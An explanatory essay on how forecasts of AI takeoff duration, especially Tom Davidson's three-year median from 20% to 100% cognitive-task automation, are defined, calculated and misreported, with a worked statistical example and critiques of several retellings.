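# How estimates of AI takeoff duration are reported, quoted and misread

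## Takeoff durations, medians, ranges and conditions

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from partly useful to able to do all human cognitive work, or far more than all of it. AI systems already do some of the work of building better AI systems. If their share of that work grows, progress may speed up, which raises their share again. People disagree about whether this feedback loop would run for months or for decades. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, one of the best-known studies of the question, Tom Davidson argues that a faster takeoff leaves less time to see clear evidence of danger and to do safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones. It also leaves less time for the technology to spread beyond whoever has it first.

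Nobody has observed an AI takeoff, so every estimate of its duration comes from judgement or from a model. These models are sets of equations linking computing power, research effort and automation, which the modeller runs forward from partly guessed inputs. The reports on them are long, and most people who hear of them hear only the headline figure, without the conditions, ranges, definitions and warnings that the authors attached to it.

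### What a duration measures

A takeoff duration is the time between two AI milestones, so an estimate is interpretable only if both are stated. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) measures from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate 100%, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. He calls the 20% threshold fairly arbitrary, but argues that 5% could reflect a few one-off successes such as automated driving, and that by 50% AI might already be transforming the economy.

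An older convention comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom measures takeoff from human-level AI, roughly where Davidson's measure ends, to AI that far surpasses people. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online discussion of the relevant chapter, in his categories a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one lasts months or years, and a fast one can take minutes.

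The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, uses another pair of start and end points. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) measures takeoff from an "automated coder", an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a company building advanced AI, to superintelligence.

Estimates of takeoff duration depend heavily on the milestones chosen, even within one study. Davidson's model gave a median of about three years between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate 100%. For Bostrom's interval, from human-level AI to superintelligence, Davidson's best guess was less than one year. If one article says "three years" and another says "under a year", both may be reporting the same work accurately.

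Forecasts can also use the same name for different milestones. In the AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast*, superintelligence is an AI vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task. In the group's later model, the gap between the AI and the best humans must be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, the host asked the group's Eli Lifland why its scenario *AI 2027* had put superhuman AI in 2027. Lifland first asked how superhuman, because "the answer changes depending on what milestone you're talking about".

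A takeoff duration also differs from an arrival date, which is when AI reaches a single milestone. The AI Futures Project estimated the two separately when it published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its *Timelines Forecast* (2025) estimated when a superhuman coder would arrive, and the takeoff document estimated how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence. A person can expect a late start and a short takeoff without contradiction. In Davidson's framework, if the difficulty of reaching human-level AI stays fixed, a faster takeoff means a later arrival, because weaker systems have helped less along the way.

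Lifland's own views show how timelines and takeoff durations can move separately. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), he put the automated coder about a year and a half later than his model did, and AI that matches top experts at virtually everything about a year and a half earlier. The gap between his two dates is therefore about three years shorter than the model's. "Lifland's timeline got longer" would be true of the coder but would mislead a reader interested in takeoff.

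### What AI could do and what it does

Davidson's milestones concern what AI could do, whether or not it has replaced any workers. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the engineering and workflow changes a task needs, and could finish them within a year if they made them a priority. "Automate" also requires enough computing power to run AI in place of every person now doing the task. The *Takeoff speeds report* calls takeoff measured this way capabilities takeoff. It separates this from impact takeoff, the time AI takes to go from a significant effect on the world to a transformative one.

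Economic measures are better for describing AI's impact. One of Davidson's is the time world economic growth takes to rise from 5% to 20% a year. He also cites the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

Takeoff in AI's effects can be slower or faster than takeoff in its capabilities. Regulation and caution could keep capable systems out of the economy for decades, so that their effects build slowly. Or the delays could last until AI is strong enough to overcome them, and the effects would then come all at once. Davidson thinks it plausible that AI could be able to kill everyone if it wanted to before it actually adds $10 trillion a year to world output, which would make the time from the economic milestone to the dangerous one *negative*. So an estimate of a three-year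 takeoff in capabilities doesn't show when AI will have replaced office workers.

### One invented forecast

Most of the remaining terms describe a spread of possible answers, and they are easiest to follow in an invented example small enough to check by hand. Suppose a forecaster splits takeoff into a coding stage, which ends when AI writes all of an AI company's software, and a research stage, which ends when AI does all of the company's research. She gives each stage a 55% chance of taking one year, a 20% chance of taking four years and a 25% chance of taking ten. She also assumes that the stages are independent, meaning that the length of one doesn't help predict the length of the other.

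Multiplying the chances for the two stages gives the chance of each combination. A two-year takeoff requires both stages to take one year, and 0.55 × 0.55 is about 30%. A five-year takeoff can happen in two ways, with the slower stage first or second, so the chance of one order is doubled. The two right-hand columns are used later.

| Total | Stages (years) | Probability | Running total | Probability if 20% never finish | Running total |
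|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 + 1 | 0.55 × 0.55 = 30.25% | 30.25% | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| 5 years | 1 + 4 or 4 + 1 | 2 × 0.55 × 0.20 = 22% | 52.25% | 17.6% | 41.8% |
| 8 years | 4 + 4 | 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% | 56.25% | 3.2% | 45% |
| 11 years | 1 + 10 or 10 + 1 | 2 × 0.55 × 0.25 = 27.5% | 83.75% | 22% | 67% |
| 14 years | 4 + 10 or 10 + 4 | 2 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 10% | 93.75% | 8% | 75% |
| 20 years | 10 + 10 | 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% | 100% | 5% | 80% |
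| Never | | | | 20% | 100% |

The mode is the single most likely total, here two years, but there is about a 70% chance that the total will be something else.

The median is the value with half the probability below it and half above. In a table with gaps like this one, the median is the first total at which the running sum of the probabilities reaches 50%. Here, that total is five years.

The mean is the average of the totals, weighted by probability: 2 × 0.3025 + 5 × 0.22 + 8 × 0.04 + 11 × 0.275 + 14 × 0.10 + 20 × 0.0625 = 7.7 years. The slow cases pull it above the median. This is usual in takeoff forecasts, since a takeoff can last for decades but cannot take less than zero time.

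A percentile is the value below which a given share of the probability lies, and a percentile range runs from one percentile to another, usually from the 10th to the 90th. The forecaster's 10th percentile is two years and her 90th is fourteen. Even this wide range excludes the one case in sixteen in which takeoff takes twenty years.

A percentile can be counted from the fast end or the slow end, so it helps to check which is meant. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, called the scenario an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning faster than about four-fifths of possible outcomes. In a table of durations, where low numbers mean fast takeoffs, the same scenario would be near the 20th percentile.

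### Many runs and one run

The table is practical because the example has only two inputs with three values each. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Project's model and 8 in METR's own. With three values for each of 33 inputs, a full table would need more than five quadrillion rows. Modellers therefore use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws each input at random from its range, runs the model and records the answer, thousands of times. With 10,000 draws of the invented forecast, about 3,000 would give two years and about 600 would give twenty, and the median would again be five years.

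The result depends on how the modeller links the inputs. If whatever slows the coding stage slows the research stage equally, there are no mixed cases and the total is two years (55%), eight (20%) or twenty (25%). The mean stays at 7.7 years, but the median drops to two and the 90th percentile rises to twenty. Real models specify such correlations, but modellers mostly have to guess how strong they are.

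A faster method is to run the model once with every input at its median. Each stage has a 55% chance of taking one year, so its median is one year, and the single run gives 1 + 1 = 2 years. The median of all the runs is five years. A summary could accurately call either number a median, so the AI Futures Project lists them as separate statistics and warns that they sometimes differ significantly. The single run can also give the longer takeoff, as it did in Davidson's study with his best-guess inputs.

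Subtracting the median times of two events does not reliably give the median time between them either. In the invented forecast, the median time to finish the coding stage is one year and the median time to finish everything is five. Subtracting gives four years for the research stage, but the median for that stage is one year. Calculating a takeoff duration by subtracting one published median date from another can produce the same error.

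### Conditions and adjustments

So far the forecaster has assumed that takeoff finishes. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that it never does, perhaps because of a ban or because progress stalls for good. The probability of each total then falls to four-fifths of its earlier value, as the right-hand columns show. The cumulative probability is 41.8% at five years and 45% at eight, and it passes 50% at eleven. The median over all cases is therefore eleven years, compared with five years among the cases that finish. The 90th percentile becomes "never", and the mean is no longer finite.

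"Five years" is now a conditional result, one that holds only if a stated assumption holds. For some purposes it is the better number, such as when an official is planning for a takeoff that does happen. But the full result is "five years, if it finishes", and the condition is easy to leave out.

Even the original source does not always make its conditions clear. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) announced that the group's forecasts would from then on assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with, for example, no government stepping in to slow it. The update acknowledges that the group had not been very clear about this before. Its supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, while some of its forecasters were explicitly assuming none. Readers therefore could not reliably tell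 whether an earlier figure allowed for such slowdowns.

An all-things-considered forecast is what an author expects after adjusting a model's output for whatever the model leaves out. If the invented forecaster's model covers only the two stages, and she corrects only for the chance of a permanent halt, the model's median is five years and her all-things-considered median is eleven. The adjustment can also shorten a forecast. With Lifland's inputs, the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model gave a 43% chance that the step from automated coder to superintelligence takes under three years. His own figure was 60%, chiefly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. The model's median is therefore longer than three years and Lifland's is shorter, so "the AI Futures median" could mean either one.

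### Four misreadings

Four mistakes are worth watching for when a figure like the invented one passes from a report to its readers.

1. Taking the median as a prediction: "takeoff will last five years." Only 22% of the cases that finish take five years, while 30% are shorter and 48% longer.
2. Taking the median as a minimum: "we have at least five years." The most likely outcome in the whole table is two.
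3. Taking the most likely value as the median: "there is an even chance that it will be over in two years." The chance is 30%. The slip often surfaces later, when someone sets an old mode beside a new median and reports the difference as a change of mind.
4. Taking a conditional result as unconditional: "there is an even chance that it will be over in five years." With a one-in-five chance that takeoff never finishes, the true figure is about 42%, and even odds take eleven years to arrive.

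## How the "three years from 20% to 100%" figure was calculated

Davidson published the study behind the three-year figure in June 2023, after circulating a draft earlier that year. He did the work for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Three years was the last of his five estimates, which went from eight years to twelve, then to five, four and three as he added detail to the calculation. Understanding the figure therefore depends largely on knowing what he added and why.

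### The start and end points

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson's starting point is AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, with each task weighted by the total pay people earned doing it in 2020. "Cognitive" covers anything a person could do remotely or does with the brain, so a plumber's choice of how to fix a leak counts, but the physical labour of fixing it doesn't.

With these weights, the start point can be stated in dollars. World output was about $100 trillion a year and about half of it went to workers, so a fifth of their work was worth about $10 trillion a year. When Davidson wrote, estimates of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, which suggested to him that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. The three years therefore start from a level of automation that AI was still far from reaching in 2023.

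AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that could readily perform every cognitive task as well as a human professional, and one working copy is enough. The end point is slightly more demanding because it requires enough copies to replace everyone. Davidson finds that this requirement usually changes the answer by less than a year, because by then there is plenty of computing power to run the copies.

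Under the "readily" requirement, organisations have up to a year to adapt, but automating part of a job usually means reorganising the rest, which can take far longer. An AI that could take over a fifth of cognitive work without much reorganisation would already have to be very capable, perhaps almost as capable as one that could take over everything. So the strict definition puts the start point closer to the end point.

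### The distance

Davidson calculates takeoff duration by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train AGI than to train an AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations) at the efficiency of 2020 algorithms. His best guesses are 10^36 FLOP for AGI and 10^32 for the 20% system, a ratio of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude. He considers anything from about one to about eight orders of magnitude plausible.

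The evidence for four orders of magnitude is indirect. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size, or about five orders of magnitude, might cover the distance. A comparison with human brains gives about two. A brain 10% larger goes with roughly five extra IQ points, which Davidson extrapolates "heroically" to about 120 extra points for a brain ten times larger, and an AI model ten times larger might need 100 times the training compute. The distance could also exceed five orders of magnitude if AI can learn a fifth of cognitive work from tasks that last seconds but must practise on tasks that last months to learn the rest.

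In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, one reviewer of the draft rated Davidson's handling of this evidence a serious problem. The reviewer argues that the distance should run from the cognitive task that is easiest for AI to the one that is hardest. Brain size can't measure that, because people of different ability are good and bad at roughly the same kinds of task, while AI can be superhuman at one and useless at another. The reviewer therefore treats the brain figure as a minimum, and argues that several minimums should be combined by taking the largest, whereas Davidson seemed to be averaging them. The objection looks sound. Davidson concedes that the brain argument ignores AI's uneven strengths, but he still counts it towards the best guess of four in his published summary. A wider distance would make takeoff slower.

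### The speed, and five estimates

The speed is how fast effective compute grows in the largest training run, the single biggest computation that anyone uses to produce an AI model. Davidson splits it into three factors:

effective compute = software efficiency × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add. He assumes all three grow faster after "wake up", his term for the moment when investors and governments realize how much AI is worth.

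The simplest version of the calculation gives eight years. It includes only human investment, as if people built and demonstrated each new AI but never put it to work. Effective compute at first grows about fivefold a year, partly because developers can devote a growing share of the world's AI chips to one training run. Once that share reaches its limit, effective compute grows only about 2.5-fold a year, or 0.4 orders of magnitude. The larger share of chips covers one of the four orders of magnitude. The other three, at 0.4 a year, take seven and a half years, which Davidson rounds to eight.

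Davidson then moved to the Full Takeoff Model, a simulation of the world economy that the research group Epoch programmed for him. It includes obstacles that the simple version leaves out. For example, new chip designs take time to reach production, and researchers duplicate one another's work, so ten researchers achieve more in ten years than a hundred do in one. In this model, takeoff lasts about twelve years with human investment alone.

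Including the research that AI does itself brings the estimate to **five years**. If AI takes over half of all research tasks, people can do the other half at twice the rate, so output at least doubles. It can rise further because there may soon be far more AI workers than there were human ones, but the tasks that people still do limit the increase. Davidson's guess at the strength of that bottleneck caps it at eightfold. In general, if AI has automated a share *a* of the tasks, output rises by a factor between 1/(1 − *a*) and 1/(1 − *a*)³. At 20% automation the factor is between 1.25 and about 2, and at 75% it is between 4 and 64.

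In the simulations this feedback shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5, from twelve years to about five. A footnote on Open Philanthropy's page gives a check that needs no simulation. Let *x* be the share of tasks still to automate, which falls from 0.8 to 0 during takeoff. At a constant speed of 1, takeoff lasts 0.8 units of time. If the speed is instead 1/*x*, so that progress is twice as fast when half the tasks remain, takeoff lasts 0.8²/2, or 0.32 units. Dividing 0.8 by 0.32 gives 2.5, which matches the simulations, so the speed-up doesn't come from some obscure part of the code. The check doesn't test whether research really does speed up as people concentrate on fewer tasks, because it makes much the same assumption.

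**Four years.** The five-year figure came from setting every input to Davidson's best guess. He then ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random. For nearly every input, his best guess is the median of the draws, so the five-year figure is close to the result at median inputs.

Some combinations of inputs contradict what people could see in 2023. If AGI needs fairly little compute and the distance is wide, AI able to do 20% of tasks would already have existed. Davidson therefore kept the compute needed for AGI fixed and redrew the other inputs whenever a run implied that current AI could readily automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of AI research and development (R&D). This removed many of the widest distances. The median distance fell from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3, and the median takeoff fell to about four years.

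The random draws also include cases where AI R&D is much easier to automate than the rest of the economy. In these runs, AI has taken over much of the research by the time it can do 20% of the world's cognitive work, so progress is already fast at that point. This brings the median down to 2.9 years, or about three.

Davidson's table lists only the eight-, five- and three-year results, while the twelve- and four-year results appear in the text above it. Readers who look only at the table see a steady fall and may miss that treating human investment carefully was enough alone to lengthen takeoff by half. Without AI automating research, the estimate is closer to a decade than to three years.

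### Two tables with the same median

Davidson published two sets of percentiles, both in years. One comes from the simulation, and the other is his all-things-considered forecast, which he made by adjusting the simulation's percentiles by eye. Each set has a column for the whole economy and a column for the software and hardware R&D that improves AI. Low percentiles correspond to fast takeoffs.

| Percentile | Economy: model | Economy: Davidson | AI R&D: model | AI R&D: Davidson |
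|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 3 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 10 | 9.6 | 12 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 20 | 14.6 | 25 |

For the whole economy, Davidson's median is almost identical to the model's, even though he adjusted the model's results in two opposite directions. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff under one year, mostly because AI might improve in a sudden jump that the model can't represent. He also made takeoffs about 30% longer in general, because gathering data and putting AI to work take time. These changes nearly cancel at the median but widen the range. Davidson's 90th percentile is more than sixty times his 10th, compared with about sixteen times for the model.

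In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post about the draft, he gave roughly even odds of a takeoff under three years but called his probabilities "not robust". He meant that new arguments could easily change them a lot, and that he would probably come to think them unreasonable even given what he knew at the time.

The medians for AI R&D are longer, at 4.3 and 5 years, even though AI R&D is easier to automate than the economy as a whole. This is because each duration is measured from when that category reaches 20% automation. AI R&D reaches 20% early, while progress is still slow, and the economy reaches it later, when AI is already speeding up research. The five-year figure is more relevant to readers mainly interested in the feedback between AI and AI research, but the abstract gives only the figure for the economy.

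The model's durations also exclude runs in which AI doesn't reach 100% automation by 2100. Based on the dates Davidson reports, that is between 10% and 20% of runs. Takeoff in these runs is probably slow, since the conditions that delay AGI in this model also tend to lengthen takeoff. So 12.5 years is the 90th percentile only for takeoffs that finish by 2100.

The summary is also inconsistent. The text puts the 90th percentile at about 11 years, but the table puts it at 12.5, so "0.8 to 11 years" and "0.8 to 12.5 years" are both faithful quotations. The main text places "wake up" at the point when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, while a footnote on the older copy of Open Philanthropy's page gives 3%. These differences don't affect the three-year median.

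### Why easier AGI means a faster takeoff

The amount of compute needed to train AGI affects takeoff speed more than any other input. A lower requirement makes takeoff faster for two reasons. First, the distance from the 20% milestone to AGI can't be larger than the gap between today's best AI and AGI, so if AGI is close, that distance must be short. Second, the largest training runs still use a small share of the world's chips when takeoff begins, so developers can move quickly by taking a bigger share. Davidson calculates that human investment alone would cover a distance of two orders of magnitude in two to three years.

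He tested this by rerunning the simulation with a median requirement of about 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36. The median takeoff duration fell from 2.9 years to 1.7, and the 90th percentile fell from 12.5 to 6.1. The median year of full automation moved from 2043 to late 2033.

This is easy to confuse with the earlier result that a faster takeoff means a *later* arrival if the difficulty of AGI stays fixed. Davidson quantified that result in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, where a takeoff two years shorter delayed full automation by three years. If the difficulty is uncertain, as it is in the simulation, fast takeoffs tend to come early. People can therefore cite the same model to argue that a fast takeoff means we have more time or less.

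### What the model leaves out

The model's biggest omission is the delay between building an AI and using it, because it assumes that AI starts work as soon as it is able to. Davidson thought that AI could go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them in about three years, but that people would take about ten years to go from using it for 20% of economic tasks to using it for more than 95%. His reasons were slow adoption, resistance from workers and caution about handing decisions to machines. He wasn't confident in the ten-year estimate, which assumes the AI does what its developers intend, but it is a better starting point than three years for estimating how quickly work will change.

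Delay might also affect capabilities, though it isn't obvious in which direction. If developers are slow to use AI in their own research, progress is slower. If delays shrink as AI gets better, takeoff could be faster. Davidson partly allows for this through the one-year limit in "readily", which shortens the distance. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer doubted that a shorter distance could always stand in for delay. In some runs software progress accelerates almost without limit, which is impossible if there is a minimum delay before anyone uses each improvement.

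Davidson lists other gaps:

- The model has no place for training data or for the simulated environments in which AI practises. If these are slow to produce, takeoff is slower.
- Progress is smooth. Davidson put about 6% on a jump around human level worth more than ten years of earlier progress.
- People whose tasks AI takes over move at once to other useful work. In a written reply to criticism, Davidson agreed that modelling the delay would slow takeoff, though not by much, since the research that drives takeoff is less likely to lose whole jobs to AI.
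- Companies don't decide how much to invest. Spending follows a path that he chose, which speeds up at "wake up". In the same reply he called this "a significant weakness of the report".
- The author's own figures allow for ordinary testing, but not for an unusually large effort to slow down out of fear of catastrophe.

Epoch later built a model called GATE that addresses the investment problem. In comments on GATE, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt judged that it better represents how companies would earn money from automation and spend it on new chip factories.

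The percentile ranges don't cover most of these gaps, because they only show how the answer varies when the inputs change and the equations stay the same. The draft's reviewer thought the equations could be badly wrong, and compared the project to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity. The reviewer still valued it as a baseline, but expected reality to differ a good deal. Davidson chose his wider range by eye to try to allow for such errors.

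### What the abstract invites people to quote

Most readers will see the result in the abstract, where Davidson writes that "the model's median prediction is just 3 years". Much of the abstract is careful, in that it gives both milestones and the 2020 weighting, attributes the figure to a model and calls it a median. But it gives no range for the duration, and for the distance it gives only the best guess, a factor of 10,000. It doesn't mention the 2100 condition or the missing delays, and the word "just" presents the number as small.

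Someone who quotes that sentence accurately will pass on a single number. The table with the range comes several screens later, after the diagrams. Adding "with an 80% chance of between 0.8 and 12.5 years" would have taken ten words, and a journalist could have copied them along with the three-year figure. Davidson can't control what people quote, but he chose which figures were easiest to find. The reviewer had asked for more detail in the draft's abstract and short summary, and wanted the conclusions described as those of a model given certain inputs. The published abstract describes them that way but omits the range.

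### Dates that have aged

The simulation also produced dates, which are 2023 estimates. Its median for AI that could readily automate every cognitive task was 2043, ten years earlier than in Bio Anchors, the Open Philanthropy forecast from which Davidson took his estimates of the compute needed for AGI. In 1% of runs, such AI arrived by about September 2025, a date that has passed without it. In METR's simpler 2026 model, AI does 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. That milestone is easier than automating all cognitive work, so the two dates aren't directly comparable, but few people now working on these models would use 2043 as their starting estimate.

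The filter on the random draws is also out of date. Davidson rejected any run in which current AI could readily automate more than 5% of AI R&D. That was reasonable in 2023, but AI now does a real share of that work. Anyone rerunning the model would need to choose a new limit, which could change the three-year figure, since the filter lowered the median by about a year.

People often update the date of AGI but keep the three-year duration, even though both depend on the compute needed for AGI in this model. Davidson's rerun gives a median takeoff of 1.7 years for someone who expects AGI in the early 2030s because it seems easier to build than he assumed. Other changes, such as faster investment, could also bring the date forward, but they would change the duration by different amounts.

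## How the three-year figure changed in retelling

Most people who repeated Davidson's figure got the number right. They more often changed the description of what AI could do at the start and end of the three years, the width of the range, or whether "three years" meant a length of time or a date. Davidson made some of these changes himself in interviews, where he spoke less precisely than he wrote.

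### Tasks, jobs and the economy

Scott Alexander's essay *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in June 2023, was based on the January draft. It reports a prediction of about three years from AI that can do "20% of all human jobs", weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. Davidson measured cognitive tasks rather than jobs. If everyone in an office spends one day a week on paperwork that AI could handle, AI can do 20% of the office's tasks but nobody's whole job. AI that could replace a fifth of the staff would have to be more capable, so less than three years might remain before it could replace everyone.

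Alexander then explains that by "can automate" he means the AI is in theory smart enough to do the task. Companies would still have to fine-tune it for each task and supply the machinery, such as a robot body for plumbing. This should stop readers from expecting AI to be doing all physical work when the three years are up. But his definition is looser than Davidson's "readily", which requires that organisations could finish adapting within a year. AI might be smart enough for a fifth of all tasks well before organisations could adapt that fast, so on Alexander's definition takeoff starts earlier and could last longer.

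Near the end of the essay, AI goes "from 20% of the economy to 100% in ~3 years". Without "can", the sentence reads as a forecast of what AI will actually be doing. Davidson's guess for that was about ten years to go from 20% to 95%.

Rational Animations, a YouTube channel that makes animated videos about AI risk, covered the model in a script by Liu and Writer. The script also widens the end point. The question in the text accompanying the video is when AI will automate all "human cognitive labor", but the script gives the result as the year in which AI can automate "all human labor", which a viewer would reasonably take to include physical work such as bricklaying.

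Davidson stated the milestones most fully in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. He counted driving as a cognitive task because the hard part is deciding what the car should do, but he didn't count carrying boxes on moving day. He also explained why he fixes the value of each task at its 2020 level. When AI takes over a task, the task becomes cheap and its share of the economy shrinks. Farming shrank in a similar way, from nearly the whole economy in 1500 to under 5% now, although people eat more than ever. Without the fixed 2020 values, AI could do almost every task and still seem to account for very little of the economy. Neither Alexander's summary nor the video script mentions 2020.

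Davidson's example in the interview doesn't match his report. He supposed that the world pays drivers $2 trillion a year and called this 2% of all economic tasks, because it is 2% of world output. The report weights tasks by pay, and pay makes up only about half of world output, so the same drivers' work would count as about 4%. By the interview's arithmetic, the 20% milestone would be worth $20 trillion a year, twice the report's figure.

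### A different takeoff under the same name

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) change the milestones most, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American policy research organisation RAND. They describe Davidson's model as estimating the time "from human-level AI to substantially superhuman systems". That is Bostrom's interval, for which Davidson's best guess was under a year. In the next paragraph they report his finding that yet another interval, from AI that "marginally accelerates R&D" to AI that can fully replace human researchers, may last "a few years rather than decades".

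The second description is close to Davidson's separate estimate for AI R&D. His own median was five years, and he gave a one-in-ten chance that it would take 25 years or more. "A few years" fairly describes the median, but the RAND report gives neither number. It also says that the assumptions about automating research dominate the model's output, whereas Davidson found that the compute needed for AGI mattered most.

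Language models drafted most of the RAND report, and its human authors directed, checked and revised the text. A change in what Davidson means by takeoff is a more ordinary explanation for the wrong interval than model error. His personal website now describes his work on takeoff speeds as asking how long it will take to get from broadly human-level AI to superintelligent AI, which is not how he used the term in 2023. Anyone who combines his current definition with his old figure will get the three years wrong.

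### The median and the range

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Davidson explained the median without statistical terms, saying that takeoff was as likely to last less than three years as more. The host, Luisa Rodriguez, had just asked about tasks that AI could "at least in theory" automate, so listeners heard the milestone and the odds together. Davidson's wording should help listeners avoid the common mistakes of treating three years as a minimum or as the only likely answer.

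He was less consistent about the distance, meaning how much more effective compute AGI needs than the 20% system. In the interview his best guess was a factor of 3,000, and he considered anything from 10 to a million plausible. The published summary gives a best guess of 10,000 and a range up to about 100 million. The interview's figure of 3,000 is close to the simulation's median distance.

The Astral Codex Ten essay makes a clearer statistical mistake. It says that Davidson "averages out" his simulations to get a "mainline world", then calls the result his median scenario. The slow runs put the average far above the median. Davidson's full table ranges from 0.3 years at the 1st percentile to 28 at the 99th. Even if every run took only as long as the nearest percentile below it in the table, the average takeoff would last 3.5 years. If the runs are spread evenly between the listed percentiles,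 the average is about 5.5 years. So three years is right as the median but much too low as the average.

Alexander goes on to ask, "What are the confidence intervals?" but never gives a range for the takeoff duration. His two charts don't give one either. He describes one as showing the inputs to compute, and the other as showing how much compute the biggest AI probably has in each year. He instead discusses whether forecasters tune their models until the date of human-level AI matches what people around them already expect. He suspects this happened with the 2043 date but trusts the three years more, because there were no prior expectations about takeoff speed for Davidson to match. This reason is weak, because the same essay describes a long dispute over takeoff speed between researchers at Open Philanthropy and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects a sudden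 jump.

The essay has a section on sensitivity, which readers of the report's abstract wouldn't get. Alexander calls every number in the model "at best an educated guess" and describes changing the inputs in the online version. The date of AGI moved easily. The sharp acceleration was harder to remove, but it disappeared when he assumed that extra researchers add almost nothing or that the remaining human tasks hold everything up. It also disappeared when he switched to the model's "conservative" settings, even after he had put those two inputs back, and he couldn't tell which other input was responsible. He tested the date and the shape of the curve but not the three-year figure, though a reader could finish the section thinking that he had tested it and found it robust.

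The Rational Animations script reports the range best. It attributes the three-year figure to the model, calls it a median, and adds a 10% chance of less than ten months and a 10% chance of more than twelve years. These details match the report and take one or two sentences of narration, so a popular format can include the range.

The script still doesn't mention that Davidson's durations exclude runs in which full automation comes after 2100, although it gives a 10% chance of that just before these figures. When those runs are counted, the chance of a takeoff longer than twelve years is higher than 10%.

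### One year in place of three

Shortly after giving the median, Davidson gave the 80,000 Hours audience a more intuitive argument. By the time AI can do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, it may already do 40% or 50% of AI research tasks. At that point, he said, "you could easily imagine that really it's just one year" before AI can do everything, because a tenfold larger "brain" would be like going from chimpanzees to humans and then making the same jump again. He called this "kind of the default".

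The report doesn't support one year as the default. Its simulation gives about a 15% chance of a takeoff that short, and Davidson's own adjusted forecast gives a little over 20%. He said in the interview that the report assumed AGI would need too much compute, and that a lower requirement would make takeoff faster. But when he reran the model with a much lower requirement, the median was 1.7 years. He may have meant only that one year is easy to picture in cases where AI is doing half of AI research.

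The written summary of the episode opens with this passage, and the sentence about even odds comes much further down. Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy, has a page titled *Tom Davidson on how quickly AI could transform the world* that contains only the one-year quotation and a link to the episode. The quotation is accurate and includes both milestones, but someone who reads only that page will take Davidson's estimate to be a third of his actual median. The editors presumably chose the passage because it is more vivid than the median, which is the figure the modelling supports.

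### When a duration becomes a date

The Future of Life Institute's podcast page *Tom Davidson on How Quickly AI Could Automate the Economy*, dated 8 September 2023, lists a chapter called "AI takeoff in 3 years". The chapter lasts almost 16 minutes, so listeners will have heard far more than the title. People who only skim the list could think either that takeoff lasts three years or that it is three years away, which would mean September 2026. The title of the preceding chapter, "From 20% to 100% automation", shows that the first reading is correct.

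Alexander comes near the same confusion when he writes that the three years would worry him less if he were sure that AI couldn't already do 20% of jobs. The worry is fair, since the estimate starts from that milestone and not from the day of publication. But three years is a median, so if the milestone had passed in June 2023, there would still have been a 50% chance of takeoff lasting beyond June 2026, and a reader couldn't have treated that month as a deadline. Davidson thought that 20% was probably far off, but he told 80,000 Hours that GPT-4 had made him less confident, and that with some work AI might reach 10% that year or the next.

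The Rational Animations script converts the duration into dates by subtracting three years from 2043, the model's median year for full automation. It says that "in this scenario" AI could automate 20% of labour by 2040. Subtracting one median from another doesn't necessarily give the median start date. In this model, runs that finish in the 2030s tend to take less than three years, and late runs tend to take more.

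### Conditions and delays

Davidson said several times in the 80,000 Hours interview that progress would be this fast "absent a specific effort to slow down". Alexander includes this condition, but in a footnote to the sentence about the whole economy. The Good Ventures quotation and the video script leave it out.

Retellings better preserved a second condition, which is that AI keeps improving through larger and more efficient versions of current methods. According to the video script, if AGI needs a fundamentally different approach, no amount of compute will be enough and the framework doesn't apply. Alexander ends his account of the dispute with MIRI by saying that the framework is a model of how the current paradigm will proceed, and that readers can "take it or leave it".

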